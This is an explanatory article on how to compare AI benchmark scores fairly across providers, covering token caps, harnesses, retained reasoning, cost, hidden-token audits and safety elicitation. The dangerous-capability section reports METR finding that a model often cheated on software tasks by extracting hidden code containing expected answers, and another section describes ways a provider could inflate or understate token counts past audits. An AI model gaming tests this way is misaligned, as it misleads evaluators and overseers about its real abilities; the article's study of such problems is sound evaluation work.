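Accuracy over finished tasks is biased, although it looks fairer. Models tend to reason longest on the problems they find hardest, so the 30 tasks cut off by the cap are probably harder than the 70 that remain. The lengthy model's 90% is therefore accuracy on an easier set of tasks. A model that solved one easy task and ran out of tokens on the other 99 would score 100%.

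Suppose the tester then raises the cap until both models finish every task. The brief model gets one of its two remaining tasks right, and the lengthy model gets 15 of its 30 right. The scores are now 77% and 78%, so both earlier gaps came almost entirely from the cap.

Without a rerun, the tester can still work out how much the cap could matter. If a model gets $C$ of $N$ tasks right and has $T$ answers cut off with no answer given, its score with a sufficient cap would lie between

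$$\frac{C}{N} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{C+T}{N}$$

assuming that the finished answers stay the same. The range is 76% to 78% for the brief model and 63% to 93% for the lengthy one. Because the ranges overlap, the capped run can't show which model is better. Comparing the models only on tasks that both finished would at least give them the same exam, but it would still be an easy one.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a narrower estimate. It multiplies the share of answers cut off by the difference in pass rate between finished and cut-off answers, and flags any result of 4 points or more. This gives 0.30 × 90 = 27 points for the lengthy model and about 1.6 for the brief one. The product always equals accuracy over finished tasks minus accuracy over all tasks. It would be the right correction if the cut-off tasks were as easy as the finished ones. They are usually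 harder, so the estimate is usually too large, as it is for the lengthy model, whose real loss was 15 points.

All these calculations require a separate count of cut-off answers, which testers handle differently. Akimitsu left 133 cut-off answers unscored, which hardly matters among 45,600 planned responses. Moon counted responses that reached the cap without a valid answer separately from wrong answers. With a cap of 64,000 tokens on the 2026 AIME, none of Moon's 360 calls ended that way. OpenAI's API marks a cut-off response "incomplete" and gives the cap as the reason, which makes these responses easy to count.

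Verma recommends raising the cap on a sample of tasks until almost no answers are cut off and the score stops rising. OpenAI suggests starting with at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together. The cap has to be high enough for the model that reasons longest, at the highest effort level in the comparison.

A tester can't always raise the cap far enough. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), which tests models on a guessing game, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash at "high" used 30,000 to 61,000 tokens reasoning in a single call and reached its 64,000-token limit before completing its answer. The study used "medium" for Gemini instead, and at that setting it beat both other models, which ran at "high".

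Limits on time and money can cut off runs in the same way. In the SWE-Bench Pro tests by Sun and colleagues, a repair that passed every check still counted as a failure if the run cost more than $5. Terminal-Bench limits the time for each task, and Sun and colleagues multiplied that limit by three to nine for four models on slower hosting. Higher effort uses more time and money, so a run can fail for reasoning too long even if it never reaches a token cap.

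## Choosing what to hold equal between providers

Holding one condition equal usually makes another unequal. For example, if a tester raises the token cap until neither model's answers are cut off, one model's run may cost several times as much as the other's. The right condition to hold equal depends on what the comparison is for.

Evaluators have three main options. Running every model through the same minimal interface shows how the models compare without special help. Running each model with its provider's recommended settings shows what performance each provider's customers could get. Matching the runs by cost or by tokens shows which model does more with the same resources.

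### The same minimal interface for every model

One of ARC Prize's two arguments for its Standard harness is that a shared interface allows a "consistent, apples-to-apples comparison across providers". If each model had a harness with features designed for it, a reader couldn't tell how much of a gap in scores came from those features. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* also aims to give every test-taker, human or AI, the same procedure. Tools such as code execution stay off unless the model's published configuration enables them.

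The other argument is based on the benchmark's purpose, which is to measure how far current AI is from artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize defines AGI as a system's ability to learn anything people can, as efficiently as they can. It believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. On this view, a model's need for retained reasoning to do well is a limitation.

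Later results make this argument more plausible than it looked in July 2026. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 81.2% with the Standard harness, so the condition is demanding but a model can largely meet it. GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier score of 7.8% had made it reasonable to suspect that the games were nearly impossible with that harness.

The comparison with people is a weaker argument for a harness that discards reasoning. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so it treats scores from harnesses with such tools as the combined performance of the model and the tools. But the human testers could remember why they had made their last move, and a harness that discards reasoning after each action takes that memory away from the model. ARC Prize's definition of AGI also refers to a "system", and the way a system preserves its reasoning is arguably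 part of that system.

### Each provider's own settings

OpenAI argues that tests should match how models are trained and deployed. It trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, and runs them the same way in ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that drops the reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions it wasn't trained for and that users of those products don't encounter. According to OpenAI, ARC-AGI-3 was not the first public benchmark on which a surprisingly low score turned out to come from a generic harness that dropped reasoning.

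This is a good argument for someone who wants to know how well Codex will repair their software. OpenAI goes further and recommends that anyone comparing models rely on tests with these settings, because they best match real use of its own products. That is a reason to test OpenAI's models this way, but the equivalent for Claude or Gemini would be the settings that Anthropic or Google recommends, and the three companies' settings may not help their models equally. Some customers also use models through a gateway or their own harness that loses the reasoning, and a score without retained reasoning may predict their results better.

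Providers that choose their own settings can also tune them for the benchmark. The Decoder reported that François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, proposed a limit in response to OpenAI's results. He rules out any harness built specifically to beat the benchmark or that includes information about its format, but accepts general-purpose API settings that every customer can use and that the provider did not develop for ARC-AGI-3.

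ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists scores from custom harnesses separately from verified ones, and one entry suggests why the limit is needed. ARC Prize submitted a "Human Intelligence Harness", described as "maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness". It scored 95.3% on the public games in April 2026, months before any model's official score came close. If people put enough of their own understanding of the games into a harness, the score is presumably weak evidence of the model's ability.

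Retained reasoning and compaction easily pass Chollet's test. Schema, the harness with which Zeng and colleagues reported 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol, probably fails it because they built Schema for these games. Its method of having a model write down the rules of its environment as a program could still be useful elsewhere. It would be harder to judge a general feature that a provider developed after seeing its model fail a benchmark and then released to all its customers. Outsiders can check that such a feature is available to everyone, but not why the provider built it.

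Chollet grants that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". The Decoder reads the response as a concession that ARC Prize's original score put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Clear reporting helps readers see that the conditions differed, but it doesn't show how much the difference affected the scores. Readers would need a second score for each model under shared conditions to determine that.

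ARC Prize's current policy can provide that second score. Under the policy, ARC Prize "may" report results with both the Standard and the Provider Adapter harness, so a model can still appear with only one score. The policy says that ARC Prize reports the two results separately and labels each one, but its own *Results* list omits the labels.

Testing both ways is also expensive. The twelve GPT-6 Astra runs, covering two harnesses at six effort levels each, cost about $358,500 at retail prices. The policy caps each semi-private run at $10,000, but the cheapest of these cost $17,332. ARC Prize must have made an exception or stopped applying the cap to this benchmark.

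### Whether an interface can be neutral

A shared interface gives every model the same input, but it may suit some models' training better than others'. A model that has learned to rely on its private reasoning will probably write sparser notes than one that has learned to work from visible text. The first model loses more with the Standard harness. The three leading models scored 16 to 48 points lower with that harness than with the adapter, so the same restriction had very unequal effects.

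Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on what it is meant to measure. If working from notes is part of the ability being tested, the model with worse notes should score lower. But if the aim is to measure how well the models reason about unfamiliar games, differences in the quality of their notes distort the comparison.

A "provider-neutral" interface may also be one company's former design. According to The Decoder, one point of contention in July was whether ARC Prize had used an older "OpenAI-style completions API" that lacked features Claude's API already offered. If so, the harness treated the two companies differently even though it looked the same for both. Most gateways copy that older format, which OpenAI's newest models no longer fit well.

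Sometimes a common harness can't run a model without special changes. When METR (2026) moved its tests to the Inspect framework, it produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before, partly because some models would have needed significant changes to the software that handles their tool calls.

Any interface will suit some models better than others, but a tester can still choose one without favouring any provider and fix it before seeing the results. This protects against tuning for the benchmark, which may matter more than fitting the interface perfectly to each model's training.

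The shared interface also doesn't have to be minimal. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes tests that gave every model the same generous conditions:

- a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, between ten and a thousand times what benchmarks typically allow
- compaction once the conversation passed 130,000 tokens
- up to 999 submissions per attempt, with a second model ending the run if it found three or more consecutive submissions equivalent

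Compaction, which summarises a model's history once it reaches a set length, removes much of the penalty for long reasoning, but some inequality remains. The threshold is about 65% of the smallest context window among the tested models, so a model with a larger window has its history summarised long before that window is full. The provider's API still determines whether a model keeps its hidden reasoning until then.

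### Equal cost or equal tokens

In 2025, ARC Prize argued that every benchmark score should be reported with its cost, because a developer can "buy" accuracy with more computation. It wrote that "naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science". On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark of grid puzzles, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% at $200 per task, 400 times the cost of the released o3, which scored 60.8% at 50 cents. Costs were much closer for OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 58.7% at 41 cents per task, and Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40% at 37 cents, so the difference in cost is unlikely to explain the gap in their scores.

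One objection is that some users don't mind the cost. A company looking for a flaw in its payment system may prefer the model that finds it for $500 to the one that usually misses it for $5. A tester can answer this by publishing each model's score at several budgets, so readers can choose the budget that applies to them. Measuring the resources each model uses is harder, especially when the reasoning is hidden.

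Providers' tokenizers divide text into tokens differently, so equal token counts don't mean equal amounts of text. In ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's tokenizer turns each character of a game grid into about one token. If another provider's tokenizer put two grid characters into each token, the same token limit would hold about twice as many frames of the game. For visible text, a tester can avoid the problem by counting characters or by running all the text through one tokenizer. Neither method works for reasoning the tester can't read, so the tester has to rely on the provider's own token count.

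Even a correct token count doesn't measure computation. A large model uses more computation per token than a small one, and providers rarely publish their models' sizes.

**Price.** ARC Prize calculates costs from public retail prices, not from what a run costs the provider. This makes sense for buyers, who pay those prices. But retail prices include the provider's profit margin, or its loss if it sells below cost to gain customers, so a cheaper run doesn't show that the model needed less computation.

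An equal budget can also help some models more than others. In *More compute, more capability*, the AI Security Institute reports that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. It measured the longest computer security tasks, in human working time, that models could complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this length from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The gap between newer and older models widened as the budget grew, so a comparison at 2.5 million tokens would understate the newer models' lead at larger budgets.

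### Reading two cost curves

Suppose a tester runs two models at four effort levels and records the average cost per task. The figures are invented.

| Effort | Cost, model A | Accuracy, model A | Cost, model B | Accuracy, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | $0.10 | 40% | $0.30 | 45% |
| medium | $0.20 | 52% | $0.60 | 58% |
| high | $0.40 | 60% | $1.20 | 70% |
| max | $1.60 | 64% | $2.40 | 76% |

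Model B wins at every effort level, by 5 to 12 points, but it also costs more at every level. To compare them at 60 cents per task, take B's score at "medium", 58%, and estimate A's score from the two nearest points on its curve. Accuracy often rises by a similar amount each time the cost doubles, so it makes sense to interpolate on a logarithmic scale:

$$60 + (64 - 60) \times \frac{\ln(0.60/0.40)}{\ln(1.60/0.40)} \approx 61.2$$

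At 60 cents, A leads by about 3 points. At $1.20, the same method gives A about 63%, and B leads with 70%. The curves cross at about 75 cents, so A is the better choice below that cost and B above it.

The 61.2% is an estimate, because no effort setting makes A cost exactly 60 cents. A buyer can instead take the best measured score within the budget, which is 60% for A and 58% for B. Neither method shows how A would score above $1.60. Extending A's curve would be a guess, since its accuracy might level off or its maker might not offer a higher setting.

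The result also depends on prices on the day of the test. If B's provider halved its prices, B's "high" run would cost 60 cents, and B would lead by 9 points at that cost even though neither model had changed. A tester who publishes token counts and prices separately lets readers redo the calculation when prices change.

For difficult agent tasks, cost per success can be more useful than cost per attempt. The AI Security Institute found that cost per success falls and then rises as the budget grows. Each success is expensive on a small budget because almost no attempts succeed, and on a very large budget because much of the money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. Two models can reach their lowest cost per success at different budgets, which is another reason to compare whole curves.

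### Auditing hidden token counts

If the provider supplies the only count of hidden tokens, the count may be worth checking. Most research on checking such counts concerns billing, because customers pay for reasoning they can't see. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes two ways a provider could cheat. The provider could report more tokens than the model generated, or add useless text to the reasoning and count that too. Publishing the reasoning would not prevent the padding.

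*CoIn* (2025) proposed an audit by a trusted third party. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and commits to them with a hash tree. This lets the auditor check individual blocks without seeing the rest, and makes later changes detectable. The auditor then samples some blocks and tests whether they are relevant to the answer. The method detected inflated token counts with a success rate of up to 94.7%.

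PALACE, a method from *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), uses the prompt and the answer to predict how long the reasoning should have been, without access to the reasoning itself. It treats a reported token count far from the prediction as suspicious.

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest provider could get past both. For *CoIn*, the provider could copy the model's real reasoning several times and commit to the copies as well. The audit accepted the copies because each was as relevant as the original. The most successful version of the attack raised the token count by 1,469% on average, which would turn a genuine $100 bill into one of about $1,569. Rejecting exact duplicates didn't stop this, because adding a few tokens to each copy made it look new.

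When another model rewrote the answers in a longer style, the PALACE prediction rose by 30%, so the provider could report 30% more reasoning without looking more suspicious. Hoque and colleagues also evaded a statistical test by Velasco and colleagues that has access to the full reasoning text. They overstated every tenth count by 10,000 tokens and understated the others by 41, which raised the total by 51% without detection.

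None of this is evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google inflates its counts. Hoque and colleagues show that these audits couldn't rule out inflation, because they check evidence the provider controls. A reliable count would have to come from the computation itself. One option is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign a record of what it ran. The environment has to cover the model's generation of the text, because a protected counter alone would also count padding the provider fed into it. Another option is a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the stated computation. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the overhead of proofs by requiring them for only a small random sample of requests.

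The latest proposal, *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026), gives each call a signed receipt and lets the provider postpone the proof until someone requests an audit. In a test with eight calls, postponing the proof cut the delay from 1.2 seconds to under 9 milliseconds. With signed receipts, the prototype processed requests at 94% to 107% of the normal rate on five models, so the effect on speed seems manageable. Providers would still need to adopt the scheme.

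In benchmark comparisons, a provider may instead have an incentive to understate its token counts so that its model looks efficient. Doing so on every request would cost it revenue, but the loss would be trivial if it did so only on benchmark runs it recognised. Audits designed to catch overcharging may miss this. In the statistical test, for instance, a low count makes the provider look more honest.

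When the reasoning is hidden, equal retail cost is a safer basis for comparison than equal token counts. An inflated token count doesn't distort a comparison of what buyers will pay, as long as the provider inflates everyone's bills equally, because buyers would pay the inflated price too. But the same inflation would give a researcher the wrong answer about which model reasons more efficiently.

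### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Safety testers often need to know whether a model could do something dangerous, such as carry out a major cyberattack, under any conditions that an attacker could arrange. This doesn't require equal treatment of different providers' models, because the tester compares each one with a danger threshold. If *f(s)* is the model's true success rate with settings *s*, and *s₀* are the settings in the test, then

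$$f(s_0) \le \max_s f(s)$$

where the maximum covers all the settings available to the attacker. A score under restricted reasoning is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do.

When a harness discards a model's reasoning, a score above a safety threshold is more informative than a score below it. Suppose the threshold is 50% on a set of hacking tasks. If the model scores 60%, it has crossed the threshold, and a better harness wouldn't change that. If it scores 30%, the tester can't conclude that the model is safe, because it might score above 50% with its reasoning retained.

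The AI Security Institute found the same problem with token budgets. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in its computer security suite only with at least 10 million tokens. Its simulated attack "The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens. If a model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, the Institute treats that score as a lower bound. But on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

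A lower bound also assumes that the successes are real. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. With cheating counted as failure, METR estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a human about 11 hours. The estimate rose to more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, which should make such cheating easier to detect. Hidden reasoning can therefore lead to overestimates as well as underestimates.

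In its example guidelines for finding the limits of a model's ability, METR (2024) recommends using the best available harness, with at least step-by-step reasoning, a command line and a way to manage long tasks. If testers have several versions of the harness or model, they should use the score from the highest-performing one. They should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically.

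METR divides failures by how easily a tester could fix them. A run that stops because of an incorrect token limit is a "spurious" failure, and the tester should fix the limit and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. A "real" failure, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea, still counts as a failure if honest efforts to fix it don't work. METR also recognises "tradeoffs", where a change helps on some tasks but hurts on others.

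On ARC-AGI-3, discarding a model's earlier reasoning seems to cause spurious failures, since two general API settings removed most of the problem for GPT-6 Astra. Across all benchmarks, discarding it looks more like a tradeoff, because gpt-oss-20b solved more ScienceWorld tasks without its earlier reasoning. Safety testers should therefore test models both with and without their earlier reasoning, rather than assume that keeping it always gives the higher score.

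Choosing the highest of several scores is risky because that score may be partly due to luck. METR suggests improving the harness on one set of tasks and then scoring the model on another. METR describes these guidelines, which are not binding, as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may also comply in other ways, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. The code's safety chapter applies only to what the Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models".

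Appendix 3.2 of the *Code of Practice*, available in full in an unofficial online copy (Zacherl, 2025), requires companies that sign this chapter to use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" and to minimise the risk of underestimating the model. They must at least match what relevant malicious users could get out of the model, and also match its expected use, for example with an equivalent harness and tools. The listed methods include adapting the amount of computation during the test.

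The appendix doesn't mention retained reasoning. But if a provider's API retains reasoning by default, a malicious customer gets it without effort, so a test that discards it would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams also need enough computing budget for long runs and reruns, and access to the model's chains of thought "as appropriate". That phrase is vague enough that people could disagree about when an outside tester should see the raw reasoning.

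Outside testers also depend on the provider to know whether they have brought out the model's full ability. For its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on the model's reasoning and partly on OpenAI's statements about elicitation. When METR later tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a setup guide for the Codex harness. The provider's recommended settings are therefore a sensible starting point for a safety test, but an attacker may find better ones, so testers should look for them too.

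### Which basis fits which question

| Question | What to hold equal | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which model does better without features from its provider? | The same minimal interface | How well each model's training suits that interface |
| Which model does better in its maker's own product? | Nothing beyond the tasks and grading; each model uses its provider's settings | How much of the gap comes from the settings |
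| Which model will do better in a company's existing harness? | That harness | Whether the harness loses one model's reasoning and keeps another's |
| Which model gives the best results for a given budget? | Retail cost, read from curves over several budgets | How long current prices will last |
| Which model reasons more efficiently? | Tokens, with an allowance for different tokenizers | Whether the providers' hidden counts are correct |
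| Could a model reach a dangerous capability? | The danger threshold; each model uses the best settings the tester can find | Whether an attacker could find better settings |

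## Judging whether two published scores can be compared

The makers of two models often don't report the same benchmarks. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in only one release.

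These figures probably overstate the problem. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the longer documents where developers often report more results. They also counted each benchmark once, so an obscure test from one company counts as much as GPQA Diamond, which many companies reported. But *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) drew on technical reports as well as announcements, and still found limited overlap in which of 52 benchmarks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. Deveci and Ataman also noticed that developers tend to drop a benchmark once their models score highly on it.

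Two developers who report the same benchmark may not have used the same tasks. The problems in LiveCodeBench, one of the most widely reported coding benchmarks, change over time. Some developers didn't give the version in their announcements, so Baack and colleagues had to infer it from the release date and the footnotes.

### Eleven facts about each score

If two scores do come from the same benchmark, the reader can look for these facts in footnotes, model cards and the tester's description of its methods:

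| Fact | What to look for | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact name, and whether it is the version on sale | Don't assume that a developer tested the public version |
| Task set | Version, public or private part, number of tasks | Assume the sets may differ |
| Effort | The label, and where it falls in that model's range | Allow for any level the model offers |
| Token cap | The limit, and how many answers it cut off | Treat a score at high effort as a possible underestimate |
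| Retention | Whether the model could see its reasoning from earlier calls | Ignore it if each task takes one call; otherwise allow for both |
| Harness | Name and version | On an agent benchmark, assume the harnesses differ |
| Tools | Code execution, web search | Allow for tools in a developer's own score |
| Attempts and selection | One try, an average, a vote or the best of several | Allow for a vote or a best-of-several score |
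| Grading | Exact answers, software tests or a second model | Ignore it for multiple choice; otherwise allow for a difference |
| Unfinished tasks | Whether the tester failed, excluded or reran them | Allow for each of these |
| Date | When the test took place, and any later revision | Check for newer versions of the score and the benchmark |

A missing fact is a problem only if it could change the conclusion. The safest approach is to assume the value that would weaken the conclusion most. Suppose a company reports that its model beats a rival by 8 points on AIME but doesn't say how many attempts the model made. OpenAI's o1 gained 9 points on that exam from a vote among 64 attempts, so a vote could explain the whole lead. If the lead were 40 points, the omission would matter much less.

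When a score is published without its reasoning setting, assuming the provider's default is risky. A developer has good reason to test its own model at a higher setting than the default, and gateways sometimes lose or change the setting an outside tester requested.

Sometimes a reader can see that two scores were measured differently but can't tell which score the difference favours. In its testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public games of ARC-AGI-3 as harder than the semi-private ones, and it expects semi-private scores to be higher. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games. Someone converting a public score into a semi-private one therefore wouldn't know whether to add or subtract points.

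### Three possible verdicts

Two scores are directly comparable if the known differences and missing facts together couldn't plausibly overturn the reader's conclusion. Checking each one separately isn't enough because, as Epoch AI observes, many settings seem unimportant in isolation but can add up to a substantial difference.

Some pairs of scores can be compared only as a bound or after a correction. A score can serve as a bound when a difference in test conditions could have moved it in only one direction. For example, if a token cap cut off a tenth of model A's answers and didn't affect model B, but A still leads, then A would also lead without the cap. The reader can correct for a difference if they can calculate its effect or replace one of the scores with one obtained under matching conditions.

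Two scores are not comparable if a difference in how they were measured could reverse their order and the reader can't estimate the size of its effect. One model may still be better than the other, but the reader needs other evidence to tell which.

Whether two published scores can be compared depends on the claim they are used to support, as well as on the scores themselves. Two scores can support the claim that model A is better even when differences in settings make "model A is 20 points better" meaningless.

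### GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, many people compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Both scores come from ARC Prize and from the semi-private games, but Astra's used the Provider Adapter harness at high effort, while Sol's used the Standard harness at maximum effort. Changing the harness alone moved Astra's score by 36 to 80 points, so the 92-point gap doesn't measure how much the model improved.

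In The Next Web's like-for-like comparison, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, with both models on the Standard harness at maximum effort. On those figures, Astra's score is about eight times Sol's, rather than almost thirteen times.

Even that pair may differ in budget, because ARC Prize may have enforced its cost limits on Sol, while Astra's run cost $26,098. If the limits stopped some of Sol's games early, Sol could score higher than 7.8% with Astra's budget. It would have to gain 55 points to reverse the order, which is very unlikely, so the two scores can be compared directly for the claim that Astra does better with only its notes.

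There is no single correct way to divide the original 92-point difference between the better model and the better harness, because the two changes reinforce each other and the division depends on which comes first. If the model changes first, it accounts for 55 points and the harness for 37. Scaling OpenAI's public result for Sol suggests that Sol would score roughly 22% on the semi-private games with retained reasoning and compaction, so if the harness changes first, it accounts for about 14 points and the model for about 78.

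Besides mixing the two harnesses, ARC Prize's *Results* list puts three models, Astra, Sol and Luna, in one GPT-6 row. It also seems to show each model's best result across effort levels. For example, Claude Opus 5's row combines 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at maximum effort with 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 at high effort.

ARC Prize had little time to test Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, so it ran the model only at high effort, where it scored 30.2%. Astra's best Standard score, 62.7%, came at maximum effort, so comparing the two puts Opus at a disadvantage. Astra's Standard score at high effort was 54.8%, which reduces the gap from about 33 points to 25. This correction is rough because "high" doesn't mean the same amount of reasoning at the two companies. Still, Astra gained only about 8 points by going from high to maximum effort, and Opus would have needed to gain about 33 to match Astra's best score.

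The dispute that The Decoder reported over ARC Prize's interface for OpenAI's models also affects July scores. If Claude could keep its reasoning while OpenAI's models lost theirs, the label "Standard" would not be enough to tell whether a model kept its reasoning when it earned a July score.

According to The Next Web, OpenAI's own ARC-AGI-3 figure for Astra was 98.6% in the draft that journalists received before the launch and 99.99% in the public announcement. The draft figure matches Astra's adapter score at maximum effort, and the public one is close to its score at high effort. OpenAI may have switched to the effort level with the better result.

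Fortune compared archived copies of the announcement and found changes to five metrics, as The Next Web also reports. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Not every change favoured OpenAI. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. Anyone who cites such a score should save a dated copy of the page.

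### SWE-bench Verified at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both reported scores on SWE-bench Verified for several generations of models. The companies didn't always run all 500 tasks, and Anthropic repeatedly changed its other settings:

| Model | Tasks | Reasoning | Trials averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | – | – |
| Claude 4 models | 500 | Off | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently off | 5 |
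| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | On | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | Maximum effort | 5 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 477 | – | 4 |

Anthropic also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a planning tool, which it removed for Claude 4. OpenAI kept using 477 tasks after o3-mini. For o3 and o4-mini, Epoch AI attributes this to infrastructure problems with running the other 23.

The number of trials is the least worrying difference. Averaging 25 trials instead of 5 makes a score more precise, but doesn't make it higher or lower on average. Scoring the answer chosen by a vote among 25 trials could shift the score itself.

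The effect of the missing tasks has a simple limit. If a model solves $C$ of the 477 tasks, its score on all 500 must lie between

$$\frac{C}{500} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{C+23}{500}$$

Suppose an OpenAI model solved 358 tasks, which OpenAI would report as 75%. Its score on the full set would be between 71.6% and 76.2%. A Claude model with 80% on the full set would be ahead, while one with 74% might be ahead or behind. Leaving out tasks probably changes the score by less than this range allows, since a task that is hard to run isn't necessarily hard to solve.

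Reasoning is harder to correct for. Anthropic tested Claude 4 with reasoning off, while OpenAI's o-series models reasoned before they acted. Treating the Claude scores as lower bounds assumes that reasoning would have helped, but Anthropic had a strong incentive to publish a high score and may have found that reasoning added little in its set-up. In tests by Sun and colleagues, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 75.3% on Terminal-Bench both with reasoning off and at "xhigh".

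The companies' harnesses may affect the scores more than the missing tasks or the reasoning setting do. A gap of a few points between a Claude model and an OpenAI model in the companies' own announcements is therefore weak evidence about which repairs software better.

Comparisons between Anthropic's own models have a similar problem. Anthropic switched reasoning on in its tests when it moved from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, so a reader can't tell how much of any gain came from the new model. In the SWE-bench Verified table Anthropic published with Opus 4.6, only Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 shared a set-up.

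### Scores from votes and second attempts

OpenAI also changed its method on AIME. For o1, it reported a score based on a vote among 64 attempts at each problem, and for o3, a vote among 8. By GPT-5, it seems to have dropped the vote and let the model use tools, with a footnote warning against direct comparison with models that had no tools.

Scoring a model on its most common answer across many attempts can raise its score a great deal without any change in the model. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts, and its wrong answers vary widely. With one attempt, it has a 40% chance of earning the point. With 64 attempts, the right answer gets about 26 votes and each wrong answer gets only a few, so the model almost always earns the point. If the wrong attempts all gave the same answer, the vote would usually pick that answer instead. The gain therefore depends on how much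 the model's wrong answers vary, and a reader can't calculate it from the final score.

Selective reruns, like those of games that scored below 80 with the Schema harness, have a similar effect. Suppose a model scores 90 on a game half the time and 40 the other half. Its average is 65. Under this rule, it keeps the 90 when it comes first and gets a second chance when it doesn't, so its expected score is

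$$0.5 \times 90 + 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 90 + 0.5 \times 40) = 77.5$$

The rule adds 12.5 points through luck alone. In practice, the second attempt was also stronger than the first. GPT-5.6 Sol replayed games at higher effort. In the run that scored 98.98%, Claude Opus 4.8 played first and Claude Fable 5 replayed the games Opus 4.8 did badly on, so that figure is a combined score for two models, not a score for either one.

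Because the rule never keeps a worse result, Sol's first pass with Schema scored at most the published 95.35%. Another model that scored 97% in one pass, with the same harness and games, would have beaten Sol's first pass, while one that scored 90% might or might not have. If Zeng and colleagues also published first-pass scores, readers could compare those directly.

### A pair that passes, and one that nearly does

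On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier and GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Epoch AI ran both models on its standard harness at maximum effort, so the two scores are far better matched than most pairs taken from two companies' announcements.

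The main doubt about this comparison is whether both models kept their reasoning between calls. In describing its methods, Epoch AI wrote that it runs OpenAI's models through Chat Completions, which doesn't return their reasoning. If the harness used several calls per problem, for example to run code, GPT-5.5 could have lost its reasoning between calls while Claude kept its own. Epoch AI may have changed the interface since then. Fable did better in this test, but until a reader can confirm that change, the 13-point lead may overstate its advantage in mathematics.

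Chance can also produce a gap between two scores. With one attempt per problem and independent results, the difference between 88% and 75% reaches two standard errors at about 70 problems. On a tier with fewer problems, the lead would be suggestive but not strong evidence.

Two scores on ARC-AGI-2, the grid-puzzle benchmark that came before the games, do pass. The *Results* list from ARC Prize gives 94.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 83.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, with dates one day apart in September 2026. The checklist turns up little that could explain the gap:

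- ARC Prize tests leading models on the same semi-private tasks, with one run and no averaging across runs.
- The model receives a puzzle and returns a grid, with no agent harness and no tools on the tester's side, so no reasoning can go missing between calls.
- ARC Prize keeps the token limits and reasoning levels in public configuration files.
- The list appears to show each model's best effort level, so neither model should be stuck with a low default.

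Effort is the least certain of these, since the companies' top levels don't match. But when ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2, going from high to maximum effort added only 2.1 points. If the semi-private set has 120 tasks, like the public one, the 10-point gap between Sol and Sonnet is about 2.6 times its standard error of about 4 points. The reader can conclude that Sol is better at these puzzles when both models can reason as much as ARC Prize allowed. The scores don't show which model is better value, because the runs may have cost different amounts.

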